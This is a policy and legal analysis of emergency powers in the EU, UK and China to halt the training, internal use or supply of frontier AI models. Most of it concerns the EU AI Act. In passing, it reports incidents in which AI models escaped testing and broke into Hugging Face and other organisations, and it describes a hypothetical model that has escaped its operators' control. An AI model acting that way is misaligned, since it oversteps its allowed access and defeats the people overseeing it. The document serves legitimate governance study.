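# Emergency authority to halt AI development in the EU, UK and China

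## What a halt order would stop, and how to compare the powers

A halt order is any binding or effectively binding state instruction to stop training, running or supplying an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A government might want one if a model were helping people build weapons, breaking into computer systems or acting outside its developer's control. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China all have laws under which officials could try to issue such an order. Legislators wrote most of these laws to deal with other matters, such as product safety, civil emergencies, foreign investment or control of the internet, so the powers differ considerably in whom they bind and how quickly they work.

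Domestic law matters here because no international body could halt AI development. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, finds that most international institutions lack the means to constrain states or AI companies. It counts loss of control over an AI system among the events that could start a crisis. It calls on governments to create crisis powers in advance, with defined triggers and democratic accountability, and to invest in technical tools such as shutdown protocols. If a crisis comes before these powers and tools exist, governments will have to use the powers they already hold.

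### What a frontier project consists of

A frontier project is a company's effort to train or run a model at or near the limit of current capability. It needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, a data centre to house and cool them, enough electricity to power it all, and skilled staff. It produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights (also called parameters), which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough chips can run the model.

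*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite photographs of cooling equipment that four buildings on Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, can supply 286 megawatts to computers. It estimates that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips are in operation there, equal in output to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (the 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000). An official with the power to seal a building or cut off its electricity could easily find a site this large. But the photographs cannot show which model the chips are training, or whether they are training one at all. Cottier and Bye had to infer that the buildings were in use from signs such as water vapour over a cooling tower. To stop one project without affecting the campus's other customers, an official would need information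 from the developer or the operator.

Weights are much harder to contain. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up about three terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Seizing a data centre does not secure a copy that somebody has already moved elsewhere.

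### Training, internal use and release

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on a large cluster of chips. Engineers save copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault. They could resume after a halt order too, unless the order also covers the checkpoints.

Once a model works, its developer can use it internally, for instance to write code or run research, without offering it to anyone else. Most duties under the EU's AI Act depend on "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model or system on the EU market, so they may never apply to a model that stays inside the company.

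A developer can release a model through hosted access, keeping the weights and running customers' requests on its own servers, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Moonshot opened paid hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It published them on 4 November (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). A single instruction to Moonshot could have ended public access to the model during those twelve days, but not after the weights were published.

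Three test cases follow from these stages.

Case A is a model in training. The developer can obey a halt order, and the machines are in known locations. The hard part is justifying the order, because the model has not yet harmed anyone and officials must rely on forecasts or early tests.

Case B is a released model. Evidence of harm is easiest to find here, since outsiders can use the model and report what it does. If the model is available only through the developer's service, an order can end access quickly. If the weights are public, an order can still stop official distribution and bind hosting companies within the country, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

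In Case C, a developer uses a model only internally, and its operators have lost control of it. Their commands no longer reliably stop the model, perhaps because it is running on machines they have not identified. Nobody has bought the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. The developer may be willing to obey a halt order but unable to do so, in which case the order would need to go to whoever controls the electricity or the network connection.

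### Four kinds of order

Regulators of ordinary goods withdraw products by forbidding further sale, having the goods taken off the shelves and sometimes recalling them from buyers. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities can restrict, withdraw or recall unsafe products, including AI systems. Withdrawal suits a hosted model in Case B, but in Cases A and C there may be no product to withdraw.

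A direction to an operator applies to an activity rather than a sale. An official tells whoever runs a facility or service to do something or to stop, such as to shut down a cluster, disconnect it or preserve the weights. The recipient could be the developer, a cloud company, the owner of the building or an electricity supplier. A direction could in principle be used in all three cases, provided the statute behind it covers that operator and that kind of danger.

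When the state seizes or takes control of a company, it takes over property, suspends the managers or blocks the shareholders' votes. The people it puts in charge then order the halt from inside the company. Their authority is broad because managers can order almost anything that would be hard to specify in a law in advance. They still need engineers to carry out the order, and those engineers may have been loyal to the managers the state has just removed.

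An informal instruction needs no legal document. A minister can telephone a chief executive, or Chinese officials can summon a company to a regulatory interview (*yuetan*) and tell it what to correct. This is the quickest method, and it works when the company expects worse consequences if it refuses. But a court has little to review, and the government has nothing to enforce if a foreign parent company tells its subsidiary to ignore the instruction.

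### Six questions for every power

The same questions apply to each power, whatever its original purpose:

- Who decides? One minister can act within hours. A measure that needs the agreement of many governments has to wait for a meeting.
- On what evidence? Some laws demand proof of a serious risk and others only a reasonable belief. In Cases A and C nearly all the evidence sits inside the company.
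- By what procedure? A duty to give notice, hear the company or obtain a parliamentary vote can add days or months.
- Against whom? A power over suppliers may not cover landlords, and a power over domestic companies may not cover a foreign parent.
- With what sanction? A fine that arrives a year later does not switch off a computer. Police entry or a disconnected cable does.
- For how long? Emergency measures often lapse after a fixed period, and a court may suspend them sooner.

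What a halt order would stop and how the powers compare depend partly on the form of law in each place. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass their own version. Under the ordinary procedure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a regulation, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, must both adopt it. The AI Act took from April 2021 to August 2024 to go from proposal to entry into force, so this procedure is too slow for stopping a training run. An emergency calls for a decision under an existing regulation, addressed to a particular company. For the most capable general-purpose models, that task falls to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

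In the UK, an Act of Parliament often lets ministers fill in or change rules later, usually by statutory instrument. Some instruments need Parliament's approval before they take effect. Others take effect at once and lapse if Parliament does not approve them in time. Members normally have to accept or reject the text whole. A court can strike down an instrument that goes beyond the powers in its parent Act, but not the Act itself. Several Acts also allow ministers to serve an order on a single company without an instrument.

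Judges in the EU and the UK can also examine the order itself. One test is proportionality, meaning whether the order is suitable for its aim, necessary and not excessive. While the case runs, the company can ask for interim relief, which is a temporary measure such as suspending the order. If a judge suspends it, even a halt that appears lawful can stop having effect within days.

In China's formal state structure, the National People's Congress passes laws and the State Council, the central government, carries them out through its ministries. The Communist Party stands above that structure, setting policy, choosing senior officials and maintaining its own bodies alongside the state's. Sometimes a state body and a Party body share the same staff. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online services and public generative AI, also serves as the office of a Party commission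 on cyberspace. A company that receives an instruction from the CAC has little reason to ask whether the officials are acting for the state or the Party. The distinction matters more in court, where a company can sue a state agency over an administrative act but has no comparable suit against a Party decision.

### Who and what each government can reach

None of the three can stop the leading American projects from training models in the United States. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring public model in Raschka's comparison was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. But European, British and Chinese officials can restrict the supply of such a model at home and act against staff or servers on their own territory.

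The EU's main developer is Mistral, a French company that trains its models at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. According to Linklaters, a law firm that worked on the financing, 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips at the site are due to start running in the second quarter of 2026. They would bring Mistral's powered capacity to 44 megawatts, less than a sixth of Horinger's. Nvidia reports that a first Mistral deployment, of 18,000 GB200 systems, is already running. So for now, French officials could reach the company's managers and its main training site without help from another government.

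This will change as Mistral expands to more sites. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* describes a separate facility for inference, the running of finished models, which was due for full operation in the third quarter of 2026. Another site, at Borlänge in Sweden, should open in 2027, and according to Verdict's *Mistral AI to invest $1.4bn in Sweden data centre*, a Swedish firm, EcoDataCenter, will operate it. Any direction to that operator would have to come from Swedish authorities or the EU. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* sets out plans for up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reported that almost none of it existed in August 2026. Customers can already choose to have their requests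 processed in the United States, where French police cannot enter a building. Politics may matter as much as geography, since Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution, is one of five large customers that have committed to buy the future capacity for around five years with no early exit.

In the UK, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, but it belongs to the American company Alphabet. A British order could stop those researchers' work but leave Google's data centres abroad running. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) reports that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest and run it through a "control plane", software for managing servers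 remotely. The Oxford researchers worry about losing access, and they point to the American export controls that temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models in 2026. Foreign control would also make a selective halt harder. British officials could have the power to a data centre cut, but this would stop everything inside it. To stop one customer's model and keep a hospital's records online, they would need the cloud company's cooperation.

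Of the three, China has by far the most AI development to stop. Its main developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) and ByteDance. Moonshot is a Beijing start-up (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), while ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). All five companies have their headquarters and senior managers in China, so Chinese officials can summon the people who make the decisions.

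These companies work close to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, meaning that a public American model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months. Raschka counts only publicly available models and adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Case C concerns those private models, and the true gap between them is unknown.

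China is much further behind in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. The gap in electricity is smaller, with over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States according to Everlyn and colleagues, but each megawatt provides less AI computing in China. Many data centres hold ordinary servers, and Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's 910C at about 0.76 of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 are each equivalent to 2.5 H100s. Huawei is also unlikely to make up the difference by producing more chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

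Officials looking for a very large training run at a single site in China would have few places to check. Among the leading Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed in depth, only two others probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, which has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A run spread over several sites would be harder to find, because China has more than 1,000 data centres with over 60 operators, and a developer may only be a tenant in the buildings it uses.

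China has less control over a released model than over the company that developed it. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. If Beijing ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, foreign companies that had already downloaded the weights could keep serving it.

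## EU AI Act powers over models already on the market

EU law distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model and an AI system. The model is the set of trained weights, and a system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission supervises the companies that supply models ("providers" in the AI Act) and can ask them to take a model off the EU market. National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems, though since July 2026 the AI Office alone has supervised many of the best-known ones. All these powers suit Case B, the released model, because they depend on somebody having supplied a product or put it into use.

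The AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). The Commission has had powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, so for now the Commission would struggle to show that one of those older models breaks the rules.

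### From a warning to a measure

A case can start with a report from the provider, since Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to tell the AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. (A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations.) The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also send a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Since the summer, the AI Office has also run a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

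The Commission needs these channels because it cannot see what happens on a developer's servers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

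Once it has a warning, the Commission can request information under Article 91, including any technical documentation the Act requires the provider to keep. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk directly, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets detailed rules for these evaluations. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means and a deadline. It can cover the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and it can request as much access as the provider gives its own employees, or more. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel to help without first advertising for experts, which would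 save time in an emergency.

Article 93 sets out the measures the European Commission may request. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its basic duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", the Commission may request measures to mitigate that risk. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's supply, or withdraw or recall the model.

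*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers to request information, to evaluate and to request measures as designed to escalate in sequence. The Commission would probably follow that sequence in an ordinary case, but the Act leaves room to move faster. Only mitigation expressly depends on an earlier evaluation. The stated condition for withdrawal is that it be "necessary and appropriate". If a provider's own incident report showed that a model was helping people attack hospitals, the Commission could argue that it did not need to test the model before requesting withdrawal. The provider would no doubt reply that it is disproportionate to demand withdrawal on less evidence than the Act requires for mitigation, which is a milder measure.

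The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. The dialogue is optional, so a provider cannot delay a measure by insisting on one. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter.

### A request backed by a fine

If a provider ignores a request to withdraw a model, the Commission would have to rely on fines under Article 101, because Article 93 does not empower it to send in officials to disconnect the model. If the refusal is deliberate or negligent, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for withholding information or access to the model. Christoph puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion. A penalty of that size makes the request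 effectively binding, so it counts as a halt order even though the word "request" suggests that the provider may decline.

Imposing a fine takes time. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file, and the EU courts can cancel or reduce the fine afterwards. Article 101 contains no penalty that grows each day the provider keeps the model online. A company that expected to earn more from the model than it would lose through a fine might therefore keep it online.

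The provider also has rights before the Commission requests a measure. Article 94 gives model providers the safeguards in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, a 2019 EU law on enforcing product rules. The Commission must state its exact grounds, explain how the provider can challenge the measure and give the provider at least 10 working days to be heard. In urgent cases involving health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

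Article 5(3) of the July rules allows the Commission to order interim measures by decision, before it has opened formal proceedings, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act. Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for the measures. It also sets no minimum notice period, so the Commission could issue a binding order sooner under this power than under any of its other powers over models.

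The Commission can order interim measures against an AI model only if it identifies an apparent infringement, but a model can be dangerous even if its provider has done everything the AI Act requires. A provider could also challenge the legal basis, arguing that the Commission has given itself a new power. Parliament and the Council wrote the equivalent power over online platforms into the Digital Services Act itself, whereas the Commission wrote this one into an implementing regulation, which is meant to lay down detailed procedures under an existing law. The Commission could answer that Article 93 of the AI Act already covers withdrawal and Article 94 already allows urgent action, so the regulation only describes how to use them together. No court has yet settled the point.

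Enforcement of an interim order is also uncertain, because Article 101 lists refusal of an Article 93 measure as a ground for a fine but does not mention interim measures. A cautious Commission would issue an Article 93 request alongside the interim decision, so that it could clearly fine a provider that refused.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The European Commission's FAQ answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" for the AI Office. In these meetings, officials and providers discuss how to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office held them throughout the year before its enforcement powers began and expects to continue or intensify them. It may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

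On 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, as Mätzler reports. The next requests concerned particular incidents. On 31 July, days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the AI Office first examined documents that both companies had volunteered and found them insufficient. By 9 October, ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, the Commission had formally asked both companies for information, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported.

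According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still asking in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson confirming that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal proceedings might open in December or January. In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission has not publicly restricted or withdrawn any model, or fined any provider.

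This record does not show how quickly the Commission would act if a released model were causing harm every day, because both incidents happened during testing. The Act excludes research done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers dispute whether it applies to these incidents. But the slow start is consistent with how the Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers over large platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

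Staffing may limit the use of these powers more than the law does. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. It also signed an open letter, described by Uuk, that urged EU leaders to use every step from evaluations to market removal and fines. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check them. Without that capacity, the Commission could use its urgent powers quickly only when the provider had already admitted the problem or outsiders had documented it.

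### National authorities and the Digital Omnibus

The second route is through national market surveillance authorities, which Article 74 makes responsible for checking AI systems in much the same way as other products. Under the main procedure, set out on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, an authority must evaluate whether a system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct the fault, withdraw the system or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be much shorter than the maximum of 15 working days. Like a model provider, the company has a right to be heard, except in urgent cases.

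If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority must impose provisional measures. It can ban or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it, or recall it. It must notify the Commission and the other member states without undue delay, and they then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must also restrict the system.

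An objection moves the dispute to the Commission under Article 81, which consults the authority and the company. The Commission then decides whether the measure is justified, normally within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it upholds the measure, every member state must take appropriate action against the system. If it finds the measure unjustified, the first state must lift it. A single country can act fairly quickly on its own territory, but extending a disputed ban across the EU could take six months. Article 80 adds a similar procedure for a system that its provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk.

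The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, removed many important AI systems from national authorities' supervision. The AI Office already had supervisory powers over systems whose developer had also built the underlying model. The new version of Article 75, published on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, makes its authority over them exclusive. This covers ChatGPT, for example, because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models. The AI Office also has exclusive authority over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep authority over several categories, including systems for critical infrastructure and those that banks or police forces provide, and over most systems that one company builds on another company's model.

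If a French or German regulator thinks that ChatGPT has become dangerous, it can no longer order a withdrawal under Article 79. It must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. This is a disadvantage in an emergency if the AI Office hesitates, because 27 other authorities that might have acted first no longer can. The advantage is that one body now supervises both the model and the chatbot, so a company cannot exploit differences between lenient and strict national regulators. Christoph points out that enforcement of EU data protection law has suffered from this kind of fragmentation.

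The AI Office has stronger powers over these systems than the Commission has over models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page, AI Office officials can inspect a company's premises in the EU, seal them for as long as the inspection requires and call on national authorities, including the police, for help. Because the seal is meant to protect the inspection, it would be a doubtful basis for keeping a data centre shut. But the AI Office also has the corrective powers in the Market Surveillance Regulation, so it can order a company to make a product inoperable. If the company does not cooperate and nothing else will remove a serious risk, the AI Office can require internet companies to restrict access to the website that offers the product. Under *Article 75c*, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

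The AI Office could therefore both ask the provider of a dangerous chatbot to withdraw the model and order it to disable the system. The order would normally have to rest on a breach of the rules for systems, and in December 2026 those rules have a large gap. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, limits the Article 79 procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and those that break the transparency rules. The same omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A chatbot that helps users break into computer networks but identifies itself as an AI may break none of the rules for systems that already apply.

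Preparation is also incomplete. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, according to 高. The Commission's separate procedural rules for cases against AI systems were still in draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) proposed changes.

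### Whether withdrawal stops a model running elsewhere

Withdrawing a model under the AI Act means stopping its supply to the EU market. If the Commission asked Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic could comply by refusing requests from customers in the EU while its servers in the United States continued serving customers elsewhere. It could also keep using the model for its own research. Even Mistral, whose managers and main training site are in France, could take a model off the EU market and keep running it on the same chips for customers in other regions.

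A withdrawal might still have effects abroad. A provider that did not want to lose its European customers might repair the model, and it would probably release the repaired version everywhere. A request for mitigation could therefore sometimes achieve more than a request for withdrawal, because Article 93 does not confine mitigation to the version Europeans use, and a company cannot easily secure model weights against theft in Europe alone. The Commission would have to show that the measure addresses a systemic risk at EU level, and a court would examine its proportionality more closely the further it intruded on operations outside Europe.

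These powers do not help if the provider has never offered the model in the EU. In May 2026 Commission officials were preparing to visit San Francisco to ask Anthropic to make its Mythos model available in the bloc, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The organisations behind the open letter regard Mythos as the leading example of a model with dangerous cyberattack abilities, but at that point the Commission could not withdraw it because it was not on the EU market.

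Article 93 is harder to use against copies of models with published weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it applies only to providers. The Commission could send a request to Moonshot, which made the model, but not to a Frankfurt firm that merely rents out servers on which customers run their own copies. If that firm had built its own chatbot on Kimi, it would be the provider of an AI system, but the German authorities would normally be responsible because another company had made the model. They would need to show that the chatbot breached one of the few rules on AI systems that are already in force.

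## EU AI Act rules for models still in training

Most duties in the AI Act begin only when a company supplies an AI system or model in the EU, so the Act hardly applies to Case A, the model in training. It covers Case C, the internal model outside its operators' control, only on a disputed reading. A few duties start earlier. Through them, the European Commission can learn that a large training run is under way, but none clearly allows it to stop one.

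### What Article 2 leaves out

Article 2(1) of the Act covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and providers that put AI systems into service there. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to a customer or for the provider's own use. In the text on INNOQ's *Article 2* page, that phrase applies only to systems, so for models only placing on the market counts. Article 2(1) also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

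Article 2(8) then takes most of Case A outside the Act. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a provider places the model or system on the market or puts it into service (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Training a model is plainly development. Even Pistillo (2025), who reads the Act broadly in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, accepts that work before internal deployment arguably falls outside it.

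This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident began in a laboratory test. To rely on this exception, the Commission would have to argue that an accident had turned that test into a real-world one.

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that plans to sell its model cannot easily rely on this exclusion. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model built only to do AI research inside the company. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act does cover once the system is in service, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo draws an analogy with REACH, the EU's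 chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By this analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that helps to build the company's next product. A recital in EU data protection law defines scientific research more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded research. A court that borrowed this definition would exempt considerably more.

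Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that a company sells to both an army and the public is therefore still covered. If a defence ministry commissioned a frontier system purely for its own use, the Commission would have no authority over it. The same paragraph preserves member states' responsibility for national security, so a government could still use its own emergency law.

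### Notice of a large training run

The earliest firm duty is in Article 52. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, nearly as many as Huawei has at Horinger, and each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of the rated maximum of an Nvidia H100. The cluster then performs 4×10^19 operations a second and passes 10^25 operations in about 2.9 days. In the next fourteen days it adds about 4.8×10^25.

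If the two weeks begin only when the run crosses the threshold, the company can wait until almost the end of day 17 to notify the Commission. By then it has used about 5.8×10^25 operations, nearly six times the threshold. With a smaller cluster, the notice could come even later. If each of Mistral's 13,800 GB300 chips near Paris does the work of 2.5 H100s, they would take 8.4 days to reach 10^25 operations, so the notice might not arrive until more than three weeks into the run.

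If the two weeks begin when the company knows that the run will cross the threshold, the deadline depends on when it made its plans. A company that finalises its plans thirty days before training must notify the Commission at least sixteen days before training starts, while one that finalises them just before the run has until day 14, when the cluster has already performed 4.8×10^25 operations. In the second case, the deadline is less than three days earlier than it would be if the two weeks began when the run crossed the threshold.

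Counting the two weeks from when a provider knows it will meet the threshold fits the text better. The words "will be met" would have little effect if a provider could always wait until it had met the threshold. Recital 112 (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*) justifies early notice on the ground that companies allocate computing power in advance and so can know the total before training ends. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate meets the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

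The notice contains little that would help officials decide whether to halt a run. According to the European Commission, the provider should state the amount of computation to two significant figures and explain how it estimated the amount. A provider that wants to show that its model poses no systemic risk should add its benchmark results, or a forecast of them. Neither requirement covers the location of the chips. The provider does not have to wait for permission, so it can carry on training while officials read the notice. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider, but the run may well have finished by then.

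A company might also deny that it has to notify at all. The Act defines a provider as somebody who develops a model and places it on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of general-purpose models those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, a company training its first model is not yet a provider and has not yet made a general-purpose model. The Commission disagrees, and its *General FAQ* tells providers to notify "when developing" a model with systemic risk. The Commission could add that Article 52 plainly provides for some notices before training ends. That answer is persuasive against a company that intends to sell the model in Europe, but much less so against one that does not.

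### When a model's lifecycle begins

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and under recital 114 they should do so throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission considers the lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run. It treats any later development of the model by the provider, before or after release, as part of the same lifecycle rather than as the creation of a new model.

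This matters a lot when a company further trains a model it already sells in the EU. In the Commission's view, the new version is still the same model, so the provider's duties already apply to it. If an evaluation had raised serious concern, the Commission could request mitigation under Article 93 and argue that only pausing the training would be adequate. This is the closest the Act comes to a halt order in Case A. The company would reply that mitigation means making the model safer, and that Parliament and the Council would have mentioned a power to stop training if they had meant to create one.

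A new pre-training run starts the lifecycle of a new model, which has not yet been placed on the market. To intervene at that stage, the Commission would have to rely on its own guidelines and a recital despite the express exclusion in Article 2(8), and a court would probably follow the article.

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail to Article 55. Signatories agree to evaluate a model during development when certain things change, such as the computing power used for training or the tools the model can use (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). Under Measure 4.2, they agree to "only proceed with the development" of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is a rule about when to stop training, but under Measure 4.1 each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

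According to Christoph, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories, and Meta has not signed. The Code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts other ways of showing compliance, though it has told companies that have not signed to expect more requests for information. The Commission therefore could not order a halt merely because a signatory had broken Measure 4.2. It would have to show that the same conduct breached Article 55. The company's own criteria would be useful evidence, since the company would find it hard to defend a risk as acceptable if those criteria had already classed it as unacceptable.

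### The dispute over internal deployment

Companies often use their best models internally before they sell them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that in February and March 2026 internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Staff may also use versions with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change experimental code or launch training runs. Case C could plausibly start with a model that has those permissions.

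The Act arguably covers such a model when it is part of a system. A company that gives an internal coding agent to staff in its Dublin office is supplying a system for its "own use in the Union", so it has put the system into service. If the agent runs in California and only its results go to Dublin, the rule on output used in the EU may apply instead. Article 2(1) covers the model itself only when a provider places it on the market. For this, Pistillo relies on recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work, and adding them makes it part of a system. Kwon and Casper use the same reasoning to conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in operational use.

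Recital 97 also contains an exception under which the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that already sells in the EU may struggle to use it. If an internal model maintains the code of a chatbot with European customers, the Commission could call that work essential, and its guidelines list essential internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. The company might answer that its engineers could do the same work without it, only more slowly. This may not matter for the most capable models, because the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats the exception as unavailable to models with systemic risk.

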